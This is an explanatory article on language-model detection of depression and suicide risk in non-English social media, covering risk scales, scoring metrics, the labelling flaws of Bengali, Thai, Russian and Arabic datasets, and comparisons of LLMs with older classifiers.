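# Detecting depression and suicide risk with language models across languages

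## What does a mental-health risk detector do, and how is it scored?

A mental-health risk detector is a computer system that labels a piece of writing, or the person who wrote it, as showing signs of depression or suicide risk. The field developed around social media. Bucur, Zampieri and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Multilingual Mental Disorders Detection from Social Media Data*, date its first well-known study to 2013. Researchers hope to use these detectors for early screening, because stigma keeps many people from seeking help and some of them write publicly about how they feel.

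The task has since extended to chatbot conversations. *Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026) cites OpenAI's count of more than 1.2 million users a week whose conversations contain explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Since January 2026, California law has required operators of companion chatbots to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" (thinking about or planning suicide).

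Most of the research uses English text. Scores for detectors tested in Bengali, Thai, Russian or Arabic vary a good deal. A low score in Bengali might mean that detectors handle Bengali badly, or only that the Bengali test was harder. To tell which, readers need to know what the task was and what the score measures.

### What goes in and what comes out

The simplest version of the task is post-level detection, in which a system reads one post and answers yes or no. In user-level detection, the system reads a person's posting history, perhaps hundreds of messages, and assigns a single label to the person. Bucur and colleagues note that the platform influences which version researchers use, because long Reddit posts often contain enough information to judge individually, while short posts on Twitter (now X) reveal little unless many are read together. In some user-level tasks, the system receives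 posts in order and is expected to flag risk early.

Classifying posts and classifying users are different tasks. A person with depression writes plenty of posts about football, and the correct label for each of those posts is "no", even though the correct label for the person's posts taken together is "yes".

Other detectors grade severity. Krishnan and colleagues had a psychiatrist sort 516 English posts from r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum for people in crisis, into four levels adapted from a standard clinical scale:

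- **Indicator:** the post mentions suicide, but carries no sign that the writer is at risk (worry about a friend, for example).
- **Ideation:** hopelessness, feeling like a burden or wishing not to exist, without a plan.
- **Behavior:** active suicidal thinking with signs such as considering a method or having access to one.
- **Attempt:** a past or imminent attempt, or another acute emergency.

Risk is divided into levels because different levels call for different responses. At the second level, a clinician would normally offer conversation, a safety plan and a follow-up appointment, while the fourth is a psychiatric emergency. A yes-or-no detector flags both the same way.

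### A sad post is not a diagnosis

The World Health Organization (WHO), in *Depression*, distinguishes the disorder from ordinary mood changes by its duration, with an episode lasting most of the day, nearly every day, for at least two weeks. The US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH) adds that the symptoms interfere with daily functioning. A single post rarely shows how long symptoms have lasted or whether they disrupt daily life. For example, "I'm so depressed today" may come from someone with a severe illness or from someone disappointed that their team lost.

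A detector can at best reproduce the label attached to a text, so the value of its score depends on that label. Krishnan and colleagues are unusually frank that they do not measure suicide risk. Their labels record one psychiatrist's reading of a post, made without an interview, a medical history or any knowledge of what later happened to the writer. Many other datasets rest on weaker evidence, such as a user's public statement of having a diagnosis. *Measuring Mental Health Variables in Computational Research* (2025) judges such proxies to have poor validity and advises researchers against sorting people into "depressed" and "not depressed", though most of the field still does this.

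### One post, three kinds of system

An invented post reads, "Three weeks now. I can't sleep, I have stopped seeing friends, and I keep thinking everyone would be better off without me." It belongs under Ideation on the four-level scale because the writer feels like a burden but mentions no plan.

**A classical classifier** works from word counts. A common recipe, TF-IDF (term frequency times inverse document frequency), multiplies the number of times a word occurs in the post by a measure of how rare the word is across the whole collection. In its basic form:

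TF-IDF = (count in this post) × ln(number of posts ÷ number of posts containing the word)

A method such as logistic regression then learns from labelled posts how much each word should push the verdict up or down. Here are made-up figures for four words, in a collection of 10,000 posts:

| Word | Count in post | Posts containing it | TF-IDF | Learned weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
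| I | 3 | 9,000 | 0.32 | +0.5 | +0.16 |
| sleep | 1 | 500 | 3.00 | +0.4 | +1.20 |
| friends | 1 | 800 | 2.53 | −0.2 | −0.51 |
| without | 1 | 1,000 | 2.30 | +0.3 | +0.69 |

The contributions add up to 1.54. Suppose the classifier also learned a starting value of −1 and every other word contributes nothing. The total is then 0.54, and the logistic function, 1 ÷ (1 + e^−total), converts it to a probability of 0.63. With a cut-off of 0.5, the classifier flags the post.

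The detector raises this flag for poor reasons. It ignores word order and so loses most of the meaning. The word "friends" lowers the score, even after "stopped seeing", because people in this imaginary collection mention friends when they are happy. The sentence "I sleep fine without my friends snoring on the sofa" would score 0.61 and be flagged too.

**An encoder model** takes word order into account. Google's BERT is the best-known example. Developers first train the model on a large body of ordinary text with no mental-health labels. It learns to turn each word into a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words, so "better" in "better off without me" gets different numbers from "better" in "feeling better". Developers then fine-tune the model, which *Large Language Models for Mental Health Applications* (Guo, Lai and colleagues, 2024) describes as further training an existing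 model on a smaller dataset for one task. For a risk detector, that dataset is a set of labelled posts. Some encoders cover one language, such as AraBERT for Arabic, while others, such as XLM-R, cover about a hundred.

A **large language model (LLM)** generates text, and a developer can turn it into a detector by writing instructions. Krishnan and colleagues gave their models a prompt, written by the psychiatrist, that defined the four levels and the distinctions a clinician weighs. The models answered with a single letter. Given the invented post below those instructions, a model should answer with the letter for Ideation.

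A zero-shot prompt contains instructions but no examples. A few-shot prompt adds some posts with their correct labels; Raihan, Puspo and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Mental Health*, used five, drawn at random from the dataset under test. A chain-of-thought prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning before the label, and the version that Raihan and colleagues chose also directs the model to the emotions in the text. Fine-tuning, unlike prompting, changes the model itself. Developers can fine-tune LLMs as well as encoders when they have access to the model's weights.

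### Hits, misses and false alarms

Suppose that a detector processes 1,000 posts, of which 100 truly show risk.

| | Detector flags it | Detector does not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| **Post shows risk** | 80 hits | 20 misses |
| **Post shows no risk** | 40 false alarms | 860 correct passes |

Accuracy, the share of all posts labelled correctly, is 940 out of 1,000, or 94%. A detector that never flagged anything would still score 90%, so researchers prefer measures that leave out the 860 posts the detector correctly left unflagged.

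Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly at risk:

precision = hits ÷ (hits + false alarms) = 80 ÷ 120 = 0.67

Recall is the share of truly at-risk cases that the detector flags:

recall = hits ÷ (hits + misses) = 80 ÷ 100 = 0.80

F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, an average that stays low if either of them is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 0.73

Lowering the cut-off makes the detector flag posts more readily. It might then catch 92 of the 100 at-risk posts but raise 108 false alarms. Recall would rise to 0.92, precision would drop to 0.46 and F1 would fall to 0.61. By F1, the detector would be much worse, even though it would miss 8 at-risk posts instead of 20. F1 gives a miss and a false alarm the same weight, which few clinicians would do. F1 also changes with prevalence, the share of at-risk cases in the test set.

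With more than two labels, researchers must also choose how to combine the results. Macro F1 takes the F1 of each label separately and averages them, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. Micro F1 pools the hits, misses and false alarms of all labels first, which lets the common labels dominate. Krishnan and colleagues report several scores for the same 516 posts, and the choice of score changes the winner:

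| System | Accuracy | Macro F1, four levels | F1, upper two levels against lower two |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF with logistic regression | 0.568 | 0.400 | 0.858 |
| MentalBERT, an encoder | 0.539 | 0.487 | 0.818 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, zero-shot | 0.591 | 0.562 | 0.836 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.494 | 0.395 | 0.860 |

The word-counting classifier comes second on accuracy and nearly matches the leader in the last column. But it never chose the label Ideation, the smallest class with 54 posts, so it would have mislabeled the invented post. The moderation service, a tool for catching content that breaks a platform's rules, leads the last column largely because it tends to choose the most severe label, Attempt, which it gave to 69 of the 123 Behavior posts.

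The prompted LLM's lead on macro F1 deserves some caution. The psychiatrist who labelled the posts also wrote the prompt, so part of that lead may come from the prompt and the labels sharing his criteria. The encoder was also at a disadvantage, because Krishnan and colleagues did not fine-tune it and trained only a logistic regression on its output. In *Depression Risk Assessment in Social Media via Large Language Models* (2026), a fine-tuned model did slightly better than a zero-shot LLM at recognising depressive emotions in English posts, with a micro F1 of 0.80 against 0.75.

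Evidence on the prompting styles is also mixed. Raihan and colleagues tested seven LLMs on eight datasets in six languages other than English, and chain-of-thought prompts generally gave the best F1. But when Krishnan and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to reason first about their Reddit posts, its macro F1 fell from 0.562 to 0.435. On 405 single sentences written by a clinician, reasoning raised the same model's accuracy from 0.721 to 0.765. Krishnan and colleagues suspect that reasoning helps with short, clean text but leads the model to stray from the rubric on long, messy stories, though two sets of texts are too few to confirm this. Raihan and colleagues' results fit that explanation, since six of their eight datasets came from X, where posts are short.

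In the English study, adding examples to the prompt barely changed macro F1, but the model ranked posts by severity more reliably. Fine-tuning has improved F1 more consistently. Raihan and colleagues fine-tuned four open LLMs on each of their eight datasets, and F1 rose above the zero-shot score in 29 of the 32 cases. Two of the three exceptions were in Bengali.

### What "low-resource" means

Fine-tuning needs labelled posts, which are scarce in many languages. Such languages are usually called "low-resource", a term that researchers use loosely. Massoud and Ahmadi (2026), in *ABAQUS*, searched the titles and abstracts of some 80,000 papers on language technology and found the term, or a close equivalent, applied to 1,073 languages, which have from a few hundred to more than a billion speakers. Nigatu, Tonja and colleagues (2024), in *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages*, read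 150 papers closely and found no agreed definition.

A language may lack any of three kinds of resources useful for risk detection. *A Survey on Recent Approaches for Natural Language Processing in Low-Resource Scenarios* (Hedderich, Lange and colleagues, 2020) makes much the same distinction for language technology in general. The language may lack general text, from which encoders and LLMs learn vocabulary and grammar. It may lack tools, such as a good translation system or, for Thai, which is written without spaces between words, a program that finds where words begin and end. Or it may lack labelled examples of the task, here posts that someone has marked for depression or suicide risk. Hedderich and colleagues point out that even English can lack labelled examples when the task is unusual enough.

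The best-known ranking of languages, from *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020), covers only part of this. It sorts nearly 2,500 languages into six classes, using the number of Wikipedia pages to measure general text and the number of entries in two large catalogues to measure labelled datasets for any purpose.

| Class | Name | What the languages have | Number |
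|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The Left-Behinds | Virtually no digital text | 2,191 |
| 1 | The Scraping-Bys | Some text, almost no labelled data | 222 |
| 2 | The Hopefuls | A small set of labelled data | 19 |
| 3 | The Rising Stars | A strong web presence, too little labelled data | 28 |
| 4 | The Underdogs | Much text, less labelled data than class 5 | 18 |
| 5 | The Winners | Plenty of both | 7 |

Bucur and colleagues use this scheme in their survey but replace the numbers with verbal labels. They class Arabic as high-resource, Russian as mid to high, and Bengali and Thai as mid. Other authors divide the scale differently. *MLAIRE* (2026) treats classes 0 to 2 as low-resource and class 3 as mid-resource, whereas *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) extends the low-resource group to class 3, which would make Bengali and Thai low-resource.

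Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues (2026) also object in *BYOL* that the classes predate modern LLMs and the web-scale text now available. They propose tiers based on word count instead, with "low" running from 5 million to 2 billion words of cleaned web text. Massoud and Ahmadi scored languages on six kinds of resource, and the new scores largely matched the order of the classes. When they compared two languages from different classes, the one in the higher class scored higher 96% of the time. But the classes accounted for only 61% of the variation in scores, so languages within a class can differ widely.

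None of these rankings is based on mental-health data, and ranking languages by that data can give a very different order. Vietnamese is in class 4 with Russian, but the survey by Bucur and colleagues lists no Vietnamese dataset for any mental disorder. It lists one for French, a class 5 language, and three for Sinhala, which they rate as low-resource.

The type of system determines which shortage of data matters. A classical classifier needs labelled posts but not a large stock of general text. An encoder is trained first on general text and then on labelled posts, so it needs both. A zero-shot LLM needs an enormous amount of general text but can produce answers without labelled posts. This makes it attractive for a language that has none, although measuring its precision and recall still requires them.

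## What data exist outside English, and who labelled them?

Bucur and colleagues searched the main publication databases for social media datasets in languages other than English that carry labels for a mental disorder. They found 108 in 25 languages, including 25 in Chinese, 11 in Arabic and 10 in Spanish. Depression is by far the most common subject and suicide comes next, while eating disorders, bipolar disorder and schizophrenia get little attention. The survey found no depression data in Cantonese, Dutch, Hebrew, Hindi or Turkish.

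The survey leaves out English, so it cannot show how far English dominates. *Large Language Models for Mental Health Prediction* (Bleuze, Fort and colleagues, 2026) reviews 201 papers from 2019 to 2024 that used language models, including encoders such as BERT, to predict mental health conditions from text. English data appeared in 153 of the papers (76.1%), Chinese in 29, Arabic in 7 and Thai in 4. The review included only free-to-read papers written in English, which probably raises the English share but seems unlikely to explain so wide a gap. Nearly half of the papers that used English data never name the language, so readers have to infer it from the models or data.

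Few clinicians take part in this research. Only 76 of the 201 papers had an author with a medical affiliation. Depression was the subject of 148 papers, and it was a significantly more common subject among papers without a medical author.

### Seven datasets in four languages

Raihan and colleagues tested their LLMs on six datasets in Bengali, Thai, Russian and Arabic. A seventh dataset, the Bengali Social Media Depressive Dataset (BSMDD), remains the reference point for Bengali, according to *BanglishDepYT* (2026). All seven are free to download but have little else in common.

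Uddin, Bapery and Arif (2019) built the older Bengali dataset from tweets and some texts collected through an online questionnaire. Sazan, Miraz and Rahman (2024), in *Enhancing Depressive Post Detection in Bangla*, describe how 5,000 tweets were reduced to a much smaller dataset. A sociology student labelled 984 of the tweets as depressive, 2,930 as non-depressive, 699 as ambiguous and 387 as incomplete sentences. The dataset keeps only the first two groups, so it contains no tweet that the labeller found hard to judge. There were about seven ambiguous tweets for every ten depressive ones, and a detector in real use would have to classify such tweets too. The sampling could also select the same tweet more than once. If copies landed in both the training and test portions, a model could score well by memorising them.

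Sazan and colleagues call the student a domain expert, and Raihan and colleagues list the dataset as expert-labelled. Readers who see "expert" in a table of datasets may assume it means a psychiatrist. *Bangla Twitter Dataset for Depression Analysis* (Uddin and Arif, 2024), a later release by two of the original researchers, labels tweets as depressive, simple negative, neutral or positive, so a tweet can be gloomy without counting as depressive.

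BSMDD is larger and, more unusually, began as English text. Chowdhury, Sujon and colleagues (2024), in *Harnessing Large Language Models Over Transformer Models*, took the depressive half from two Reddit forums, r/depression and r/SuicideWatch, and the other half from Sentiment140, a large collection of ordinary English tweets. Seven native Bengali speakers then translated and annotated the texts. They were students of Bengali and computer science whose experience of mental health came from taking part in psychological groups on social media. They settled disagreements in consensus meetings, and the paper gives no agreement score.

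After cleaning, the researchers had 28,000 texts, half of them depressive. Chowdhury, Sujon and colleagues (2024) released the public version, *Bengali Social Media Depressive Dataset (BSMDD)*, that October. It has 21,910 texts, again split almost evenly. The researchers collected only about 11,000 tweets but report 14,000 non-depressive texts, so some of these must have come from elsewhere, perhaps from Reddit posts that the annotators judged non-depressive.

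The main reference dataset for Bengali therefore contains no posts originally written in Bengali. A high score on it shows that a detector can recognise the distress of English-speaking Reddit users in translation, which is a different skill from recognising the distress of someone in Dhaka. It may not even show that, because a model can also sort most of the posts correctly by telling a Reddit confession from a tweet. The 108 include another case like BSMDD. For *Depression detection with machine learning of structural and non‐structural dual languages*, researchers made a Roman Urdu dataset (Urdu in Latin letters) by converting 3,000 English Facebook comments by hand. Many Bengali speakers write online in a mixture of Bengali and English, often called Banglish, but according to *BanglishDepYT* this mixture is rare in Bengali test sets.

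For *Detecting Depression in Thai Blog Posts*, Hämäläinen, Patpong and colleagues (2021) collected posts mostly from the writing platform Storylog. They looked for bloggers with at least 15 entries and searched for posts about depressive experiences using key words such as "useless", "fail" and "suicide". They kept posts that described a psychological, behavioural or physical symptom. This produced 472 posts showing depression, and they added 472 Storylog posts that showed none. They describe the cases as expert-verified but don't say what the experts were trained in, and they report no agreement score.

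The researchers then split the posts into sentences, and each sentence seems to have inherited the label of its post. One sentence labelled as depressed reads, in their translation, "Well, that's it. The clearest feeling for a long time." Nobody could diagnose depression from that alone, so labels like this limit how well any detector can score. The researchers also shuffled the sentences before dividing them into training and test sets, so sentences from one post can appear in both. This pushes scores up, because a model can gain from recognising a blogger's topic or style.

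The other Thai dataset, by Boonyarat, Liew and Chang (2024), consists of tweets from the COVID-19 period labelled for suicidal ideation. According to Bucur and colleagues, the labellers were graduate students and native speakers of Thai.

The Russian posts come from VKontakte, a social network popular in Russia and neighbouring countries. Narynov, Mukhtarkhanuly and Omarov (2020), in *Dataset of depressive posts in Russian language collected from social media*, searched public accounts for phrases such as "I don't want to live" and "I want to die". Specialists at a mental health centre had prepared and checked the list of phrases. Narynov and colleagues describe the people who labelled the posts as psychologists in one place and psychiatrists in another. They say the dataset has "very high validity" but publish no agreement score or other measurement to support this.

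Both Arabic datasets come from Twitter. Helmy, Nassar and Ramdan (2024) worked with 10,000 posts on depression. *Federated learning for privacy-preserving depression detection with multilingual language models* describes how they searched for combinations of words that express mental illness, removed duplicates and labelled the remaining posts by hand. Raihan and colleagues note that no expert did the labelling. The posts mix Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, with Egyptian and Gulf dialects. For *An optimized deep learning approach for suicide detection through Arabic tweets*, Baghdadi, Malki and colleagues (2022) scraped and annotated a separate set of tweets. Bucur and colleagues record the labelling as manual, but Raihan and colleagues could not establish whether experts did it.

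Even the sizes of these datasets are in some doubt, because Raihan and colleagues often give one number in their table and another in their text. (A dash marks a share that neither they nor Bucur and colleagues report.)

| Dataset | Size in Raihan and colleagues' table | Size in their text | Best available count | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali tweets (Uddin) | 3,914 | 1,100 | 3,914 tweets | 25% |
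| Thai blogs (Hämäläinen) | 33,436 | 900 | 944 posts, cut into 33,436 sentences | 50% of posts, 51% of sentences |
| Thai tweets (Boonyarat) | 2,400 | 2,200 | About 2,400 tweets | – |
| Russian posts (Narynov) | 32,018 | 34,000 | 64,039 posts | 50% |
| Arabic depression tweets (Helmy) | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 tweets | – |
| Arabic suicide tweets (Baghdadi) | 14,576 | None given | 14,576 or about 2,000 tweets | – |

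Both Thai blog figures are right, because one counts sentences and the other rounds the number of posts. For the Bengali tweets, 3,914 is the sum of the depressive and non-depressive groups. The figure of 1,100 matches nothing in Sazan and colleagues' breakdown, but it matches the entry in the survey by Bucur and colleagues. Two researchers worked on both the survey and the paper by Raihan and colleagues, so they may have carried the number over. The survey is also the source of the lower figure for the Arabic suicide tweets, and neither work explains the sevenfold difference.

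The Russian discrepancy could matter more. The dataset has 32,018 depressive posts and 32,021 others, so the number in the table covers only the depressive half. A mistake in the table seems more likely than a test on that half alone, but if Raihan and colleagues did run such a test, their LLMs could not have produced false positives, and precision was automatically perfect.

### How each kind of label goes wrong

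Manual reading is the most common way of labelling the datasets in the survey. A single post gives even trained clinicians little information, and they disagree with each other, so it is good practice to have at least two people label the same posts and to report how well they agree.

Raw agreement can mislead when positive posts are rare. Suppose that two readers each mark 5% of posts as depressive. They can agree on 90% of all posts without agreeing on a single depressive one. Cohen's kappa, the usual remedy, subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

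κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement for these two readers is 0.05² + 0.95² = 0.905, so kappa is about −0.05, slightly worse than guessing. If each had marked 25% of posts as depressive and they had still agreed on 90%, chance agreement would be 0.625 and kappa a respectable 0.73. Calculating kappa requires at least two labellers, and the older Bengali dataset had only one.

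Lay annotators have no clinical criteria and are more likely to mistake strong language for illness. But a native speaker who spends hours a day on the platform may catch slang or irony that a psychiatrist misses. Bucur and colleagues want papers to report annotators' language and cultural knowledge as well as their expertise, though some papers do not even report who the annotators were.

A second approach relies on people who say they have a diagnosis. According to *Early Detection of Depression*, the makers of the English dataset for eRisk 2017, a competition in early detection, searched Reddit's depression forum for users who reported being diagnosed, and checked by hand that the reports looked genuine. They tolerated errors in the dates because they wanted to know whether a user had ever been depressed, so a user who recovered years ago can count as positive. For a Spanish dataset, researchers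 started with 90 Twitter users who stated in their profiles that they suffered from depression, then picked out the depressive posts from their timelines. This extra step removes posts about other things but reintroduces the errors of manual reading.

Self-declaration finds only people who have seen a doctor and are willing to talk about it. The people it misses may end up in the comparison group, where a detector that correctly flags them is scored as raising a false alarm. Since willingness to disclose varies between cultures, the size of this error probably varies between languages.

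Questionnaires avoid the need for a public announcement. Several Russian datasets pair VKontakte accounts with their owners' scores on the Beck Depression Inventory, a standard list of questions about symptoms, and some Thai researchers have used a questionnaire designed for Thailand. These labels are better than a stranger's reading because they come from the person concerned. But a questionnaire is a screening tool, and its result depends on where researchers set the cut-off and on how the person felt that week. A version translated from English may also work poorly until someone has validated it in the new language. Recruiting volunteers is slow, and the datasets are small. The Russian ones cover between 531 and about 1,300 users, and one of the Thai ones covers 35. Clinical interviews are better still, but rarer. The survey lists one dataset that used them, in Polish, with 262 users.

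Labelling posts by the forum they appeared in takes the least work. *Deep Learning-Based Detection of Depression and Suicidal Tendencies in Social Media Data* uses an English dataset in which every post from r/SuicideWatch is labelled suicidal and every post from r/teenagers normal. Researchers have labelled Korean and mixed Hindi-English posts in similar ways. This method labels a post suicidal even if its writer is only worried about a friend, a case that Krishnan and colleagues place in a separate Indicator level. It also labels a teenager's desperate post normal if it appeared in r/teenagers. A detector trained on such data may do little more than distinguish posts about death from posts about everyday topics such as homework.

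### Why keyword searches make easy tests

Searching for keywords is an understandable way to find at-risk posts, which are so rare that a psychologist reading VKontakte at random would go through many unrelated posts before finding one. But using the resulting posts as a test causes problems.

In the Russian dataset, Narynov and colleagues found the depressive posts by keyword and describe the others as "usual posts such as news, blogs, advertisements". Consider a crude detector that flags any post containing one of the keywords. It catches every depressive post in the dataset, because the search let in no others. Suppose that 2% of the news items and adverts also happen to contain a keyword. Now run the same detector on 100,000 ordinary posts, of which 1,000 show risk, and suppose that only 400 of those 1,000 use a keyword. (The percentages are invented, as are all the figures for ordinary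 posts.)

| | Keyword-built dataset | Ordinary posts |
|---|---|---|
| At-risk posts | 32,018 | 1,000 |
| At-risk posts with a keyword (hits) | 32,018 | 400 |
| Other posts | 32,021 | 99,000 |
| Other posts with a keyword (false alarms) | 640 | 1,980 |
| Precision | 0.98 | 0.17 |
| Recall | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| F1 | 0.99 | 0.24 |

The same detector's recall falls because people in real distress often don't use the expected words. Its precision falls mainly because at-risk posts now make up one in a hundred posts instead of half.

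How far this applies to Narynov and colleagues' data is somewhat uncertain, because they also write that all 64,039 posts contain depression-related keywords. If so, the crude detector would flag every post and score an F1 of only 0.67. A trained model could still do much better, since adverts and news reports rarely sound like first-person complaints. A zero-shot LLM gains less from such shortcuts because it has not been trained on the dataset.

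The choice of negative posts matters as much as the keywords. The Thai blog dataset also began with keywords, but its non-depressed posts come from Storylog, the platform that supplied 400 of the 472 depressed ones. A model therefore has to distinguish depressed from non-depressed personal essays, which is a fairer test than telling an essay from an advert. The Arabic depression tweets are somewhere in between, because people sorted tweets that had all come up in a search for mental-health terms. Two datasets of equal size, both described as "depression, binary, manual annotation", can therefore differ greatly in difficulty, even in the same language.

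### Access and consent

Anyone can download 23 of the 108 datasets in the survey. Researchers can get another 15 by writing to the authors and 4 by signing a data agreement. Four are unavailable because the data are too sensitive. For the remaining 62, the papers give no information about access.

Free access affects which datasets researchers test. The survey lists only one of the 23 open datasets as questionnaire-based, and that one only partly fits the description. *Modern Standard Arabic mood changing and depression dataset* organises its data around the symptoms in the PHQ-9, a nine-item depression questionnaire, and suggests filling in the form automatically from users' last 14 days of tweets. The Russian dataset of 619 VKontakte users with Beck scores requires a data agreement, so it is harder to obtain than the keyword-built one, which is freely available and which Raihan and colleagues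 used.

There are good reasons to restrict access to such data. Bucur and colleagues found that only 18 of the 108 datasets had approval from an ethics board, and that 19 papers reported anonymising the data. Some researchers may have obtained approval without reporting it, but that seems unlikely to explain such a low number. Researchers often treat public posts as free to use, but the people who wrote them seldom expected their posts to be collected and labelled "depressive". The paper by Narynov and colleagues prints the opening words of several posts next to the writers' ages, and one of the writers was 14.

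## How do older classifiers and language models score in each language?

Raihan and colleagues presented the widest comparison so far at a workshop in March 2026. They ran seven LLMs on the six Bengali, Thai, Russian and Arabic datasets in the table above, and on two sets of tweets labelled for suicidal ideation, one in Portuguese (3,788 tweets) and one in Spanish (1,068). Each LLM labelled each dataset with a zero-shot, a few-shot and a chain-of-thought prompt, giving 168 F1 scores.

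The seven models came out in 2024 or early 2025 and are now several generations old. Three are commercial: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2 Flash. The other four are open models, whose weights anyone can download: DeepSeek's R1, Google's Gemma 2, Meta's LLaMA 3.2 and Mistral's Ministral. Current models would probably score higher, at least where the labels are accurate enough that interpreting the text better raises the score.

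### Seven LLMs on eight datasets

Averaging each model's F1 over the eight datasets gives a rough ranking. (The B in a model's name stands for billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets.)

| Model | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Chain-of-thought | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.89 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.89 | – |
| Gemini 2 Flash | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.82 | – |
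| R1 14B | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| LLaMA 3.2 11B | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

The choice of model matters more than the choice of prompt. Claude with a plain prompt does better than Gemma 2, LLaMA and Ministral do with any prompt. Chain-of-thought prompting raised GPT-4o's F1 by 0.08 to 0.11 on every dataset, but it was much less dependable for the smaller models. LLaMA's F1 on the Bengali tweets fell from 0.73 to 0.59 with either of the more elaborate prompts, and giving Gemma 2 five examples lowered its F1 in Portuguese from 0.80 to 0.63.

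The Bengali results appear to contain a copying error. The few-shot and chain-of-thought scores are identical for all seven models, whereas they match in only 2 of 49 cases on the other seven datasets. Raihan and colleagues say only that the two methods gave "comparable results" in Bengali. Their text also gives Claude's chain-of-thought F1 on these tweets as 0.84, but their table lists 0.91. If 0.84 is correct, step-by-step reasoning did not improve on Claude's zero-shot score of 0.85, and 0.91 is only its few-shot score.

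### Did the LLMs beat the earlier systems?

For seven of the eight datasets, Raihan and colleagues list the best result from the paper that introduced the data. Three of these earlier systems are encoders (Thai-BERT and LFBERT for Thai, and AraElectra for Arabic). The Bengali system is a GRU, a type of recurrent neural network, which reads words in order and keeps a running summary of them. The other three are classical classifiers. Two use logistic regression, and one uses a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees.

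| Dataset | Earlier system | Its F1 | Best zero-shot LLM | Best LLM, any prompt | Best fine-tuned open LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali, depression | GRU | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Thai, depression | Thai-BERT | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Thai, suicidal ideation | LFBERT | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Arabic, suicidal ideation | AraElectra | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Arabic, depression | Logistic regression | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
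| Russian, depression | None listed | – | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Portuguese, suicidal ideation | Random forest | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Spanish, suicidal ideation | Logistic regression | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

The column for the best prompted LLM gives the highest of 21 scores for each dataset, chosen after the results were in. By that measure, LLMs beat the earlier system on five datasets, tie on one and lose on one. Anyone building a detector has to pick a model and a prompt beforehand. Claude with chain-of-thought prompting would have won on four datasets, tied on two and lost on one. GPT-4o with the same prompt would have won on three, tied on two and lost on two. With plain zero-shot prompts, even the best of the seven LLMs beat the earlier system only in Bengali.

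The older classifiers and the LLMs may also have been tested on different posts. Raihan and colleagues copied the earlier scores from the original papers and do not say which posts their LLMs labelled. A trained classifier has to be tested on data held out from training, while a prompted LLM can label the whole dataset. They also do not say whether their F1 is for the positive label alone or a macro average, so the two sets of scores may use different formulas.

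This means the narrow wins can't count as evidence. If LFBERT was tested on a fifth of the 2,400 Thai tweets, or 480, chance alone could shift a score of 0.93 by about 0.02 in either direction, which is as large as Claude's lead.

Two other problems could bias the comparison, one toward trained systems and the other toward LLMs. The Thai blog sentences and the Bengali tweets may both have overlapped between training and test portions, which would help a trained system but not a prompted one. The LLMs still scored higher on both datasets. However, all eight datasets are free to download, and most are older than the LLMs, so the LLMs' training data could include some of the labelled posts. Raihan and colleagues report no check for this.

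The 0.15 lead over the GRU in Bengali is hard to dismiss, though it partly reflects a weak baseline. The GRU was trained on fewer than 4,000 tweets and had no pretraining on general text comparable to an encoder's.

### Why trained systems hold up in Arabic

The LLMs gained least over the older classifiers in Arabic. AraElectra scored 0.96 on suicidal ideation, higher than any of the seven LLMs, with or without fine-tuning. On the depression tweets, logistic regression on TF-IDF scores, the simplest method in the table, matched the best LLM at 0.95.

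A likely reason is that a trained system learns the habits of the people who labelled its data. A general instruction to an LLM doesn't specify how strong a complaint must be to count as depression, whereas a classifier trained on thousands of labelled tweets can learn where these labellers drew the line. If the non-expert labellers of the depression tweets relied largely on strong words, a program that counts words would easily reproduce their decisions.

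Bucur and colleagues cite Zahran and colleagues (2025), who found that slight changes to the prompt could harm an LLM's results on Arabic data, for instance by making it give answers that a program could not read as labels.

A single score for a language would mean little, since the encoders reached 0.78 on one of the two Thai datasets and 0.93 on the other. Both tasks are also yes-or-no questions. The nine Thai datasets in the survey by Bucur and colleagues include one by Benjachairat and colleagues (2024) for grading the severity of suicide risk, which is harder, and a good score on a yes-or-no task doesn't show that a model can do it.

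### How small open models fail

Ministral 8B is the weakest model in the comparison by a wide margin. Its zero-shot F1 was 0.36 on the Bengali tweets, 0.26 on the Thai tweets and 0.20 on the Thai blog sentences.

An F1 of 0.20 is lower than a program would get by labeling every Thai blog sentence as depressed. About 51% of the sentences carry that label, so such a program would have an F1 of about 0.68, or about 0.34 if the reported score is a macro average. A model has to make systematic errors to score below that.

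The model may have labelled nearly everything "no", or many of its outputs may have been unusable, such as comments on the text instead of labels. Better instructions might fix unusable outputs, but labelling nearly everything "no" would suggest that the model does not detect distress in Thai at all. Raihan and colleagues report neither recall nor the number of unusable outputs, so it is unclear which happened.

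Ministral did best in Portuguese (0.56). It did almost as badly in Spanish (0.23) as in Thai, even though there is a huge amount of Spanish text online. Thai is harder for a small model than English, but that may not fully explain the low Thai score.

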